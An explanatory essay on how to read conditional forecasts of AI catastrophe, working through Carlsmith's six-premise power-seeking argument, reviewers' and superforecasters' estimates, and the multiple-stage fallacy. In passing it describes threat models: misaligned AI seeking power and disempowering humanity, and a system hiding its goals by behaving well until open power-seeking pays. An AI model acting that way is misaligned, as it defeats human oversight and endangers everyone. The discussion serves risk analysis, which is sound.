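# Conditional forecasts of AI catastrophe: separating capability, misaligned action and disempowerment

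## What a conditional forecast of AI catastrophe says

People who study the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence often summarize their concern as p(doom), the probability that AI causes a catastrophe for humanity as a whole. A conditional forecast is narrower. It gives the probability of one event assuming another has happened, such as the probability that AI systems take power from humans if somebody builds systems capable of it. Multiplying such forecasts, one for each step on the way to disaster, also gives a single number, but readers can see how it was calculated.

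Single-number estimates of the risk of AI catastrophe reached a very large audience in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic (the company behind the Claude models), resigned and wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's team for alignment science, the study of how to get AI systems to pursue the aims people intend. In a post reproduced in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he backed Coxon and put the chance of AI killing all humans at ">10% within the next decade". The BBC programme Newsnight then asked Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on machine learning, whether he agreed. NDTV Profit's *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'* (2026) reports that he said 10% seemed "not an unreasonable estimate". NDTV's fuller account, *Could AI Kill All Humans Within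 10 Years?*, adds that he said it would be "very foolish" to assume a risk as low as 1%, and that nobody really knows how to arrive at a sensible figure.

### What the September numbers cover

An event in a forecast is something that either will or will not have happened by a given date. Hubinger's event is human extinction caused by AI, and his date is ten years off, so roughly September 2036. His probability is unconditional, meaning it assumes nothing beyond what he knew when he wrote. It already accounts for futures in which nobody builds superhuman AI, governments ban it, or researchers solve alignment in time, all of which lower it. The probability is Hubinger's own view, and Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* pointed out that Anthropic has not officially assigned one.

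Small changes in wording can produce a different forecast. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* gives Hubinger's ten-year window correctly in the body of the article, but the summary at the top refers to AI wiping out humanity "this decade", which shortens the window by more than half. Samuel Marks, another team leader at Anthropic, wrote of "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", which includes futures where people survive. This broader event must be at least as probable as extinction alone.

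An AI takeover, in which AI systems come to hold decisive power over the world, could kill everyone, some people or no one. Only takeovers that kill everyone count towards Hubinger's 10%, so it doesn't give the chance of a takeover that leaves people alive.

The number also doesn't give the chance of extinction once superhuman AI exists, although Hubinger seems to have such AI in mind. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) reports that he later said present chatbots pose a low extinction risk, and that he worries about superintelligence (AI that far outdoes the best humans at almost everything) arising when AI systems improve themselves. If nearly all of his risk comes from superintelligence, then his chance of extinction *given* superintelligence is higher than his headline number. How much higher depends on how likely he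 thinks superintelligence is within the decade, which he did not say. If he thinks it is 90% likely, the chance of extinction given superintelligence is a little over 11%, but if he thinks it is 25% likely, that chance is over 40%. A reader who takes "10%" as the risk of switching on such a system could therefore be off by a factor of four.

The same article lists Hubinger and Hinton alongside Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, and calls their figures "different numbers on the same claim". That is wrong unless the claim is so vague that no one could put a number on it. The table shows some figures that were circulating that month. Amodei's figure dates from 2025 and comes from Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). The last exchange between Hinton and Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, comes from NDTV Profit's *Godfather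 Of AI Takes On Nvidia's Jensen Huang Playing Down Slowdown Call*.

| Who | Figure | Event | By when | Assuming | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | above 10% | AI kills all humans | within ten years | nothing | Axios |
| Amodei | 25% | things go "really, really badly" | no date | nothing stated | Axios |
| Hinton | 10–20% | catastrophic harm | no date | nothing stated | NDTV Profit |
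| Huang | 0% | AI destroys the world | 2030 | nothing stated | NDTV Profit |
| Yudkowsky and Nate Soares | near certainty | everyone dies | no date | labs build superhuman AI with present methods | International Business Times |

Hinton and Huang plainly disagree, but their two numbers are compatible. Someone who expected the trouble to start in 2035 could accept both numbers. Someone could also fully accept Yudkowsky and Soares's argument and still assign a low unconditional probability to catastrophe, if they were confident that nobody will build superintelligence.

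### Conditional probability

For two events A and B, the conditional probability of B given A is

P(B|A) = P(A and B) / P(A).

The probability of B given A is the share of futures with A in which B also happens. It can differ greatly from the probability of A given B. For example, if AI ever kills everyone, superhuman AI very probably existed beforehand, but this does not imply that superhuman AI, once it exists, will very probably kill everyone.

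Paul Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, estimated the risk of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" over AI at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. Both figures are unconditional ("all-things-considered", in his words), but they are enough to calculate a conditional forecast. Let A be the event that the first year passes without loss of control, which has a probability of 96%. Let B be the event that control is lost in the second or third year. The probability of both A and B is 15% minus 4%, or 11%, so P(B|A) is 11/96, or about 11.5%. Someone who shares Christiano's estimates, and after the first year has learned only that control was not lost, should put the risk for the following two years at about 11.5%.

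In November Christiano gave more numbers, which are harder to combine. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he told a podcast the risk of an AI takeover over the next year looked more like 10% than 1%. That is looser than the headline, since his earlier 4% is also closer to 10% than to 1% by ratio. He put the chance that superintelligence arrives in the same twelve months at about one in three, assuming the industry does not slow down.

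Christiano allowed for an industry slowdown in his 10% figure but assumed no slowdown in his one in three, so dividing the first by the second, which gives about 30%, does not produce his probability of takeover given superintelligence. For the case in which developers race ahead without precautions, he said only that the one-year risk is "significantly more than" 10%.

*One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) gives a fourth figure, a roughly 50% chance of takeover if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can, with no one-year limit. The same man gave all four figures (4%, 10%, a third and a half) in one autumn, and most of the spread comes from differences in the events, dates and conditions.

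### The chain rule

Multiply both sides of the definition by P(A) and it becomes a rule for building up the probability of several things happening together:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B|A).

The rule extends to any number of events, as long as each new probability is conditional on all the earlier events. Christiano reasons this way when he writes that if people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, he expects them to lose control of it permanently, and that if this happens, most people could die. He doesn't give a probability for either step. In a report on power-seeking AI, Joseph Carlsmith assigns probabilities to six steps and multiplies them.

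A shorter chain of four steps is enough to show the arithmetic. The percentages here are invented.

- **Capability, 80%.** By 2040, somebody builds AI that outperforms humans at nearly all intellectual work. A level of ability with a date on it, like this one, is a capability condition.
- **Misaligned action given capability, 30%.** AI systems behave harmfully in ways that neither their developers nor their users intended.
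- **Takeover given both, 20%.** The misaligned systems come to hold decisive power over the world.
- **Existential catastrophe given all three, 50%.** Humanity dies out, or permanently loses most of what its future could have been worth.

The product is 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.024, or 2.4%. At these probabilities, capable AI arrives in 800 of 1,000 possible futures. It acts against what people want in 240 of those and takes over in 48 of the 240, and 24 of the 48 end in existential catastrophe.

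Assuming capability excludes the 200 futures without it, so the risk becomes 24 in 800, or 3%. The 2.4% figure is also correct, but it is the risk without that assumption. The two are close only because this forecaster was already fairly sure of capability. Reading the intermediate numbers without their conditions is a worse mistake. A reader who does this might conclude that there is "a 20% chance of takeover", when takeover happens in only 48 of the 1,000 futures, or 4.8%.

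### Two forecasters with the same answer

A second forecaster might think that AI of this kind is unlikely to arrive by 2040, but that misaligned systems would probably win if they did arrive and act. Swapping the first and third probabilities in the chain to reflect this view leaves their product unchanged.

| | Doubts takeover | Doubts capability |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | 80% | 20% |
| Misaligned action, given capability | 30% | 30% |
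| Takeover, given both | 20% | 80% |
| Catastrophe, given all three | 50% | 50% |
| **Catastrophe by this route** | **2.4%** | **2.4%** |
| If capability arrives | 3% | 12% |
| If takeover, given both, rises to 90% | 10.8% | 2.7% |

Asked for a p(doom), these two would report perfect agreement. Then a laboratory unveils a system that meets the capability condition. The forecaster who doubted takeover goes from 2.4% to 3% and hardly notices. The one who doubted capability goes from 2.4% to 12%. Now suppose that no such system has appeared, but that a large exercise convinces both of them that human defences would almost never hold against misaligned AI, so that each raises the takeover step to 90%. This time it is the first forecaster whose risk jumps, to 10.8%, and the second who barely moves. (Each piece of news here touches one step and leaves the rest alone, which is tidier than real evidence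 tends to be.)

The Los Angeles Times describes optimists who argue that even the strongest future AI would need humans to build and control things in the physical world, which would make the most dangerous attempts easy to stop. Their doubt is about the takeover step, so a demonstration of AI agents running a factory without people should shift it much more than a new record on a mathematics benchmark.

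Splitting a forecast into conditional steps doesn't make its inputs more reliable. Scribner (2026) notes in *Here's how AI could kill us all* that there is no scientific way to determine the odds, and Hinton told CNN that people who offer such probabilities are "just giving you their gut feeling". A forecaster who replaces one estimate with four is still relying on gut feeling for each, but other people can now find the one they disagree with.

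### Adding the other routes

A chain gives the probability of catastrophe by one route. Scribner distinguishes two broad paths that worry experts, humans losing control of AI and humans using it as a weapon, and the invented chain covers only the first. It also leaves out a slower possibility, in which people hand over more and more power to AI as it automates the economy, without AI ever seizing it. David Krueger, who runs a nonprofit on AI risk, raised this possibility with the Los Angeles Times.

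The law of total probability is the rule for putting the routes together. Divide the future into branches that do not overlap and that between them cover everything. For each branch, multiply its probability by the chance of catastrophe within it, then add up the results. With only two branches, A and not-A, and X for catastrophe:

P(X) = P(A) × P(X|A) + P(not A) × P(X|not A).

The four-step chain divides the thousand futures into four branches. The chances of an AI-caused catastrophe in the first three are, again, invented.

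| Branch | Futures | Chance of catastrophe | Catastrophes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No capable AI (a terrorist group might still use a weaker system to design a pathogen) | 200 | 1% | 2 |
| Capable AI, no misaligned action (a government might turn obedient AI on its enemies) | 560 | 2.5% | 14 |
| Misaligned action, no takeover (AI systems might wreck what people depend on and gain nothing) | 192 | 5% | 9.6 |
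| Misaligned action and takeover | 48 | 50% | 24 |

The total is 49.6 in a thousand, or just under 5%, about double the 2.4% product of the chain. Each of the extra risks looks negligible beside the 50% in the last row, but they add up because they apply to much larger branches. Publishing the 2.4% as "the risk from AI" treats the risks in the first three rows as zero.

Branch probabilities can be added together only if the branches don't overlap. Scribner charts experts' estimates for catastrophic harm between 2025 and 2030, gathered by MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland. The estimates are 21.5% for dangerous AI capabilities, 21% for cyberattacks and weapons, and lower for other categories, down to 12.8% for false information. Adding these figures would be a mistake because an AI system with dangerous capabilities that mounts a cyberattack would seem to belong under both of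 the top headings.

The law also provides a consistency check. The total probability is a weighted average of the probabilities in each branch, so it can't be higher or lower than all of them. Christiano's November figures, taken at face value, are a one-year takeover risk of 10% overall and significantly more than 10% if developers race ahead without precautions. To be consistent, he must put the risk below 10% if they do take precautions, although Constantin quotes no such number.

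### Scoring a forecast

Resolution criteria are written rules that specify what counts as the forecast event, by what date it must happen, and who judges whether it did. Hubinger's post included none, so people could disagree about whether his forecast would be false if a few thousand people survived in bunkers.

Superforecasters are generalists with a measured record of accuracy on questions that mostly resolve within a year or so. Researchers often poll them alongside AI experts, but predicting next year's elections accurately is only indirect evidence of skill on a ten-year question about something that has never happened.

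## Carlsmith's six steps, regrouped into three questions

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) argues in six premises that AI systems might seek power, escape human control and cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. Carlsmith's conditional probabilities for the six premises multiply to about 5%. More than thirty other people have given their own probabilities for the same chain of premises. Carlsmith was a research analyst at the foundation Open Philanthropy when he wrote the paper. He has since joined Anthropic to help design the character of its Claude models, as he announced in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025).

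### The six premises

The argument is about a kind of AI that Carlsmith calls an APS system, after three properties.

- **Advanced capability.** It outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, engineering, military or political strategy, hacking and persuasion.
- **Agentic planning.** It makes plans in pursuit of objectives, using models of the world, and carries them out.
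- **Strategic awareness.** Those models include a reasonably accurate picture of what gaining and keeping power over people and their surroundings would lead to.

A system can qualify by beating the best humans at a few of these tasks, even if it is mediocre at the rest, so the standard is lower than superintelligence. All six premises concern what happens by 2070. The short labels come from the survey that later reviewers filled in.

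1. **Timelines, 65%.** It becomes possible and financially feasible to build APS systems.
2. **Incentives, 80%.** There are strong incentives to build and deploy them.
3. **Alignment difficulty, 40%.** Building APS systems that would never seek power in unintended ways, on any input they would meet in use, is much harder than building ones that would do so but still look attractive to deploy.
4. **High-impact failures, 65%.** Some deployed APS systems do meet inputs on which they seek power in unintended ways, and the damage is severe (say, more than $1 trillion in total, in 2021 dollars).
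5. **Disempowerment, 40%.** Some of this power-seeking, taken together, grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. **Catastrophe, 95%.** That loss of power is an existential catastrophe.

The 65% for timelines is based on forecasts of AI progress that Carlsmith doesn't defend in the report, and he invites readers to substitute their own. He is unsure about incentives because planning and strategic awareness may turn out less useful than they seem, and collections of narrow, specialized systems might perform most tasks instead.

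The third premise compares how hard it is to build aligned systems with how hard it is to build misaligned ones that still look good enough to deploy. Carlsmith found it hard to assign this premise a probability. He expects full alignment to be very difficult, because machine learning selects for systems that score well on measurable behaviour without giving developers direct control over their objectives. But he also expects ordinary testing to expose many problems before deployment, unless a system is actively hiding them, and he is unsure how common successful deception would be.

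One trillion dollars is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and a sixteenth of one estimate Carlsmith cites of Covid-19's cost to the United States. The fourth premise could therefore come true in a world that mostly carries on as before. He puts it at 65% because the earlier premises already describe people building systems that are misaligned and tempting to use. The least responsible of them would probably deploy these systems, and their competitors would feel pressure to follow. He doesn't go higher because smaller failures should have served as warnings by then, and everyone involved has strong reasons to avoid a mistake on that scale.

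Carlsmith gives a 40% probability to the very large step from a trillion dollars of damage to the disempowerment of everyone. The last premise, which he says he hasn't thought about very much, covers only disempowerment that people did not intend, so it leaves out cases where humans choose to hand power to AI systems.

The product is

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051.

This is a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI, since a catastrophe could happen even if one of the premises is false. For example, a system that falls short of the APS definition might still seek power. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for such cases. He also recalculated the estimate using low-end values for all his inputs, which gave about 1%, and then high-end values, which gave about 40%.

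In May 2022 he added a note that raised his overall estimate to more than 10% but didn't revise the individual premises. In October 2023 he again compared premise by premise, setting the superforecasters' answers described below against his 2021 figures, and gave no new total.

### Three questions instead of six

Multiplying neighbouring premises together reduces the six to three, without changing the total.

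- **Capability and deployment:** 0.65 × 0.80 = 0.52. Are APS systems feasible, with strong reasons to build and deploy them?
- **Misaligned action:** 0.40 × 0.65 = 0.26. If so, does alignment prove hard, and do deployed systems then seek power at a cost of over a trillion dollars?
- **Outcome:** 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.38. If that happens, does it end in the permanent disempowerment of nearly everyone, and is this an existential catastrophe?

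The premises don't fit the three groups perfectly. The second premise concerns only incentives to deploy, and actual deployment first appears in the fourth. The 26% also includes only failures in worlds where alignment is hard. A careless company could release a dangerous system even if a safe one were easy to build, so the total chance of a trillion-dollar failure, given the first two premises, is at least 26%.

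Faster AI progress alone would not have doubled Carlsmith's estimate in 2022. If he had become certain of the first two premises, on capability and deployment, and changed nothing else, his product would be 0.26 × 0.38, or 9.9%, still short of the "more than 10%" in his note. His allowance for scenarios outside the premises could cover the small difference, but unless he had become almost certain of both premises, he must also have become more pessimistic about what happens after deployment.

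Open Philanthropy also sent the draft to outside reviewers, and Carlsmith's page *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* collects their answers. The table groups three reviewers' answers in the same way. Eli Lifland is a forecaster, Ben Garfinkel works on AI governance, and Leopold Aschenbrenner later became known for predicting very fast AI progress, though he didn't expect it when he wrote this review.

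| | Capability and deployment | Misaligned action | Outcome | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland | 58.5% | 67.5% | 76% | 30% |
| Carlsmith | 52% | 26% | 38% | 5.1% |
| Aschenbrenner | 20% | 26% | 10% | 0.5% |
| Garfinkel | 24% | 7.5% | 22.5% | 0.4% |

Aschenbrenner and Garfinkel reach nearly the same total for different reasons. Aschenbrenner gives the same answers as Carlsmith on misaligned action, but thinks people could correct the failures fairly easily. Garfinkel thinks it plausible that developers will find it easy in practice to select for systems that don't seek power, but he is more than twice as worried as Aschenbrenner about where a trillion-dollar failure would lead. Lifland's total is six times Carlsmith's, though the two barely differ on capability.

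The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah reached an estimate close to Carlsmith's. He assigned his own probabilities to the report's premises before looking at Carlsmith's figures and got 3%, which he later thought should be nearer 4%. He explained in the Alignment Newsletter that he was mainly more optimistic about possible remedies, and that the difference was tiny compared with the overall uncertainty.

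### What the superforecasters answered

Open Philanthropy then recommended a $231,000 contract with Good Judgment Inc., a forecasting company, to have superforecasters review the report and forecast the same premises. Twenty-one took part in the first round, ten classed as AI experts and eleven as non-experts. They completed nearly the same survey as the earlier reviewers, with an extra question on whether multiplying so many steps biases the answer downwards.

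The superforecasters worked alone at first, in September 2022. Good Judgment then put the questions on a platform where they could challenge one another and revise their forecasts, and other superforecasters joined. After a last round of updates in May 2023, the company took the median of everyone's latest forecast.

| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters' median, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
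| Timelines | 65% | 80% |
| Incentives | 80% | 90% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 58% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 25% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| **All six, as stated** | **about 5%** | **1%** |

In the last row, the group's overall risk estimate is about a fifth of Carlsmith's. But the group gave higher probabilities than he did to the first three premises, which are that APS systems will be feasible, worth building and hard to align.

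Grouping the answers shows where the two sides part.

| | Carlsmith | Superforecasters | Carlsmith's figure divided by theirs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability and deployment | 52% | 72% | 0.7 |
| Misaligned action | 26% | 14.5% | 1.8 |
| Outcome | 38% | 2% | 19 |

Carlsmith and the superforecasters differ by less than a factor of two on misaligned action, but by a factor of nineteen on the outcome. Multiplying the first two rows gives the chance that misaligned AI does over a trillion dollars of damage by 2070 along this route, which is 13.5% for Carlsmith and 10.4% for the superforecasters. If that happens, Carlsmith puts the chance of permanent disempowerment at about 40%, while the superforecasters put it at 5%.

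The superforecasters and Carlsmith nearly agree on misaligned action, but this is partly a coincidence, because two of their disagreements offset each other. The superforecasters give a higher probability that alignment is hard (58% against 40%) and a much lower one that hard alignment leads to a trillion-dollar failure (25% against 65%). They seem to expect that developers will struggle with alignment but probably avoid a failure that large.

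Someone who now treats the first two premises as settled can replace both capability figures with 100%, which raises Carlsmith's product to 9.9% and the superforecasters' to 0.3%. News of more capable AI therefore does not narrow the disagreement about the outcome.

### Why the superforecasters' total is 1%

The superforecasters' six medians multiply to 0.2%, but they gave 1% for all six premises together. The two numbers can differ without any arithmetical error because a median is the middle person's answer, and a different person can be in the middle on each question. The product of the medians therefore need not match anyone's overall forecast.

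Some forecasters also didn't get their totals by multiplying. One AI expert's first-round answers multiply to 0.4%, but the expert put the overall probability at 15%. These figures are inconsistent if the overall probability covers exactly the six premises, but not if the expert was also counting other routes to catastrophe.

The two rounds show that forecasts for the individual steps can be only loosely connected to the overall forecast. When the superforecasters worked alone, their medians for disempowerment and catastrophe were 13.5% and 76.5%, which gives an outcome factor of about 10%. By May 2023 the outcome factor had dropped to 2%, while the factor for misaligned action had hardly changed. The product of all six medians fell from 0.9% to 0.2%, but the median overall forecast rose from 0.3% to 1%. New forecasters had joined in the meantime, so this isn't a clean before-and-after comparison,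 but the discrepancy is still a good reason not to treat the factor of nineteen as precise.

The superforecasters' stated total of 1% gives a rough check instead. If that total and their figures for capability and misaligned action are right, the outcome factor has to be 0.01 / 0.104, or a little under 10%. Carlsmith's 38% is about four times that. This gap is much smaller than a factor of nineteen, but the two sides still differ most on the outcome.

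### Where the 6% comes from

Good Judgment separately asked the same superforecasters about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI able to match people across most intellectual work. Assuming AGI exists by 2070, they gave a 6% chance that by 2200 humanity will have gone extinct, or had its future potential drastically curtailed, because it lost control of AGI.

That question differs from Carlsmith's in three ways.

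- **The condition.** The 6% assumes AGI, while the 1% is unconditional.
- **The horizon.** The 6% covers events up to 2200, which is 130 years longer.
- **The event.** The 6% covers any loss of control of AGI with a disastrous enough result. The 1% needs all six premises to hold, including strong incentives, hard alignment and a trillion dollars of damage along the way.

The superforecasters' other answers allow an estimate of how much the condition explains. They put the chance of AGI by 2070 at 40%. Even if every one of the catastrophes in their 1% happened in a future with AGI, the chance of such a catastrophe by 2070 given AGI would be 0.01 / 0.40, or 2.5%. Getting from there to 6% takes a further factor of at least 2.4, which has to come from the longer horizon and the broader event. (This treats the medians as if they were one person's beliefs, so it is only approximate.)

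The 1% is the right figure for comparing the superforecasters with Carlsmith, since it is a forecast on the same question he addressed. Readers who want to know how dangerous AGI would be over the long run will find the 6% more relevant.

Their forecasts of 40% for AGI and 80% for APS systems by 2070 are compatible, though the gap is surprisingly large. An APS system need only outperform people at some powerful tasks, and it only has to be feasible to build, while AGI has to exist. Carlsmith accepted that the definitions differ but left open whether they differ enough to justify the gap.

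### Reasons for the gap on the outcome

The disagreement over the fifth premise is about whether a failure that causes a trillion dollars of damage would go on to disempower all of humanity. Carlsmith gives several reasons to think that humans could stop it before then. An AI system that outperforms any single person may still be less capable than large organizations with the best technology, including AI that helps them. A serious incident would also lead to recalls, new laws and perhaps international bans. He notes that people have held back from technologies before, including human cloning and, in some countries, nuclear power.

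Aschenbrenner made a similar argument when he put disempowerment at 20%. He expected misaligned systems to face many competing actors, good cybersecurity, controls on computing power and other AI systems helping with the defence. He was less optimistic about cases where AI improves extremely fast or where many systems deceive people in a coordinated way over a long period. The philosopher David Thorstad's estimate was 0.5% because he doubted that any disempowerment would be permanent.

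Other reviewers thought correction would fail. Nate Soares, who joined Yudkowsky in arguing for near-certain extinction, objected that there is only a narrow range of ability in which an AI system could do a trillion dollars of damage and humans could still stop it. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-founded the forecasting group AI Futures, put disempowerment at 95% given the earlier premises and was pessimistic about how competently society would respond.

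Soares's objection, if correct, seriously undermines the superforecasters' 5%. Their answers imply that trillion-dollar failures are fairly likely and that humans contain 95% of them, which requires a wide range of systems that are damaging but correctable. Carlsmith thinks it plausible that failures would escalate gradually, with people containing quite harmful ones along the way. But he also notes that a misaligned system with long-term goals might behave well for years after deployment because seeking power openly isn't yet worth the risk of getting caught, in which case a clean record would be weak evidence that the system is safe.

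The disagreement about the sixth premise is of a different sort. In the first round, nine of the twenty-one superforecasters answered 95% or more, and eight answered 20% or less. Forecasters who are uncertain about the same fact don't usually split like that, so they more likely disagreed about what counts as a catastrophe, or about how much it matters that humans in particular stay in charge. Aschenbrenner, who gave 50%, thought that systems nobody had managed to correct would probably be only subtly misaligned, and that their values might even be better than ours. In the final medians, this premise accounts for a factor of 2.4 out of the nineteen, and disempowerment accounts for the remaining factor of eight.

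Carlsmith wrote that the sixth premise seemed to him largely a matter of philosophy and ethics, which made him less willing to defer to forecasters on it. He also gave three general reasons for not moving far towards their overall estimate. First, the arguments in their reviews had mostly failed to persuade him. Second, their record was less proven on long-range questions, so he was unsure how much weight to give their numbers alone. Third, he had already taken into account that many thoughtful people rate the risk lower than he does.

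The first of these reasons is weaker than it looks, as Carlsmith partly conceded. Much of forecasting is deciding how much weight to give familiar considerations, and a forecaster can do this well without writing anything that changes a specialist's mind. Carlsmith did become somewhat less confident in his own view, reasoning that he had to lower his confidence to be consistent, because higher numbers from the superforecasters would have raised it.

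## When multiplying the steps misleads

Nobody disputes the chain rule that Carlsmith and his reviewers relied on, but the product can mislead if one of the steps has the wrong probability, or if a reader takes the total to cover routes to catastrophe that the steps leave out. Most critics of Carlsmith's report think such errors make the risk look too small, although one reanalysis of his model concluded that people were overestimating the risk.

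### The multiple-stage fallacy

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. According to Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, Silver listed six stages that Trump had to get through and gave him at best a 50% chance at each. Multiplying six 50% chances gives about 1.6%. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of the stages. By Silver's estimates, he had a 25% chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets gave him 75%.

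Yudkowsky, in *the multiple stage fallacy*, called this a clear instance of a general mistake. According to his diagnosis, which Kaufman quotes in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Silver probably pictured the Trump of August 2015 trying to collect delegates the next spring, when he should have pictured a Trump who had already been winning for months. That Trump must have had strengths Silver hadn't credited. Yudkowsky adds that even people who know they should assume the earlier stages went through find it hard to change their minds enough, because they are only imagining that those stages happened.

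The 2% may have been a reasonable forecast in August. The *multiple stage fallacy* entry points out that the nomination surprised many people, and that Silver more likely erred in saying that Trump, after passing four stages, would still have at most a 50% chance at each of the remaining two.

Nate Soares brought this criticism to Carlsmith's report, along with a second one about how people answer. Someone who tries to look reasonably uncertain will give answers near 50%, and then the number of steps determines the total: 12.5% for three steps and 1.6% for six. Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two, and Soares worried that it was mostly a product of the format. High totals need answers that feel overconfident one at a time. To put a six-step catastrophe at even odds, a forecaster has to average 89% per step. Carlsmith's answers average 61%. (These are geometric averages, since the steps multiply.)

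Soares's estimates show the effect on a small scale. For a three-step version of the argument, he gave 85% that the dangerous systems arrive by 2070, 95% that aligning them is comparatively hard, and 95% that deploying misaligned ones is catastrophic. These multiply to 77%. His off-the-cuff answers to the six-step version gave 69%, so splitting the same beliefs into more steps lowered the total by eight points. He thought both totals were too low, partly because he suspected himself of the same fallacy.

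His remedy is to write out survival as a chain too. Suppose humanity will survive to 2070 only if three things go right, and a cautious forecaster gives those things probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%. (Soares made up these numbers, and they are not his own estimates.) The chance of survival is then 22.5%. If the same forecaster's chain for catastrophe comes to 5%, the two totals add up to only 27.5%, when they should add up to 100%.

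Carlsmith replied that refusing to split a claim can hide how much has to happen for it to be true. His example is a prediction that you will be struck by lightning while a shark eats you, shortly after you win the lottery. Even someone judging that prediction as a single event should notice that it is a conjunction. He thought the skill lies in splitting an argument where it naturally divides, and that at least three divisions in the AI case were unavoidable: powerful AI arrives, alignment is a real problem, and people fail to solve it.

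Carlsmith had also added an appendix with shorter versions of the argument and reversed versions, in which readers assign probabilities to things going well. The reversal was meant to help with readers who see scepticism as a virtue and give a low probability to whatever claim is in front of them. Soares pointed out that it doesn't solve the multiple-stage problem. Catastrophe needs all six premises to be true, but avoiding it by this route needs only one to be false, so the reversed version pushes a cautious reader towards a 63/64 probability of safety. Carlsmith replied that the items in the survival chain are not all strictly necessary. For example, humanity might survive even if AI came within twenty years, or a mediocre research community might solve an easy version of the alignment problem.

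From the same six premises, Garfinkel got 0.4% and Soares got 69%, so the format does not dictate the answer. Soares's argument is a reason to recheck a total near 5%, especially when every input is moderate, but it can't show that 5% is wrong.

Kaufman had a personal reason to defend long chains, because Yudkowsky had attacked his multi-step estimate of whether cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) would work. Yudkowsky warns that motivated sceptics are tempted to add stages. Kaufman replied that he had wanted cryonics to work, and that he had fixed the probability at which he would sign up before building the model. He thinks going through the steps helps people avoid the planning fallacy, the habit of assuming that a plan will go smoothly. This habit leads people to overestimate the probability of complicated events, so a chain that lowers their estimates may be correcting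 a bias.

### Steps that share a cause

Failing to update on earlier steps matters most when the steps have a common cause. Suppose there are two equally likely worlds. In the hard world, alignment is difficult and each of two steps towards catastrophe has a probability of 0.9. In the easy world, each has a probability of 0.1. Averaged over both worlds, each step has a probability of 0.5, so a forecaster who multiplies the two probabilities gets 0.25.

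The correct answer is the average over the two worlds:

0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.41.

The forecaster was wrong to use 0.5 for the second step. If the first step has happened, the chance that this is the hard world is 90%, so the probability of the second step is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Multiplying the first step's 0.5 by 0.82 gives 0.41 again.

With more steps of the same kind, the error grows quickly.

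| Step | Probability, taken alone | Probability, given all earlier steps | Correct running product | Product if each step is put at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 50% | 82% | 41% | 25% |
| 3 | 50% | 89% | 36.5% | 12.5% |
| 4 | 50% | 90% | 32.8% | 6.3% |
| 5 | 50% | 90% | 29.5% | 3.1% |
| 6 | 50% | 90% | 26.6% | 1.6% |

By the sixth step, the careless product is too low by a factor of seventeen. Nearly all the uncertainty in this example is about which world we are in, and that is mostly settled after two or three steps. Someone who still answers 50% at steps four, five and six is counting the same uncertainty again each time.

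Carlsmith accepted that this could affect his own numbers. He told Soares he had been thinking about revising his fifth premise because the worlds where misaligned AI does a trillion dollars of damage overlap with those where it disempowers everyone. Very fast or very concentrated AI progress could cause both outcomes, as could incompetent responses from governments and companies. He saw less reason to think the difficulty of alignment depends on when AI arrives or how well society responds. Even so, if the first few pessimistic predictions came true, a forecaster would have reason to trust the pessimists more on the rest.

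Dependence between steps can also lower the risk. An expensive failure might frighten governments into banning the systems that caused it, and a forecaster who ignored that connection would then overestimate the probability of disempowerment.

Carlsmith suggests making the common cause a premise of its own. In the example above, the forecaster would estimate how likely the hard world is, then give separate probabilities for the steps in each world. They would no longer have to imagine being persuaded by events that haven't happened.

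### A five-step chain from 2025

A 2025 essay against *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book by Yudkowsky and Soares, estimates a 2.6% chance that misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone. The essay lists five things that could prevent this and gives each a probability that assumes the earlier ones have failed.

| What could prevent catastrophe | Chance it works | Risk remaining |
|---|---|---|
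| Nobody builds superintelligent agents | 10% | 90% |
| Roughly today's training methods produce AI that isn't catastrophically misaligned | 70% | 27% |
| More sophisticated alignment methods succeed | 70% | 8.1% |
| People shut the AI down after a near miss | 60% | 3.2% |
| The AI is unable to kill or disempower everyone | 20% | 2.6% |

Putting all five steps at 50% would give 3.1%, which is suspiciously close to the essay's total, but its estimates are not all moderate. They include a 90% chance that somebody builds superintelligent agents and an 80% chance that such agents could defeat humanity, and by the essay's own calculation, 90% at every step would give 59%. The multiple-stage criticism applies better to one of the essay's general arguments, that the case for doom has several disputed steps and uncertainty about each compounds into a low total. As the two-world example shows, this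 happens only if the doubts are about different things.

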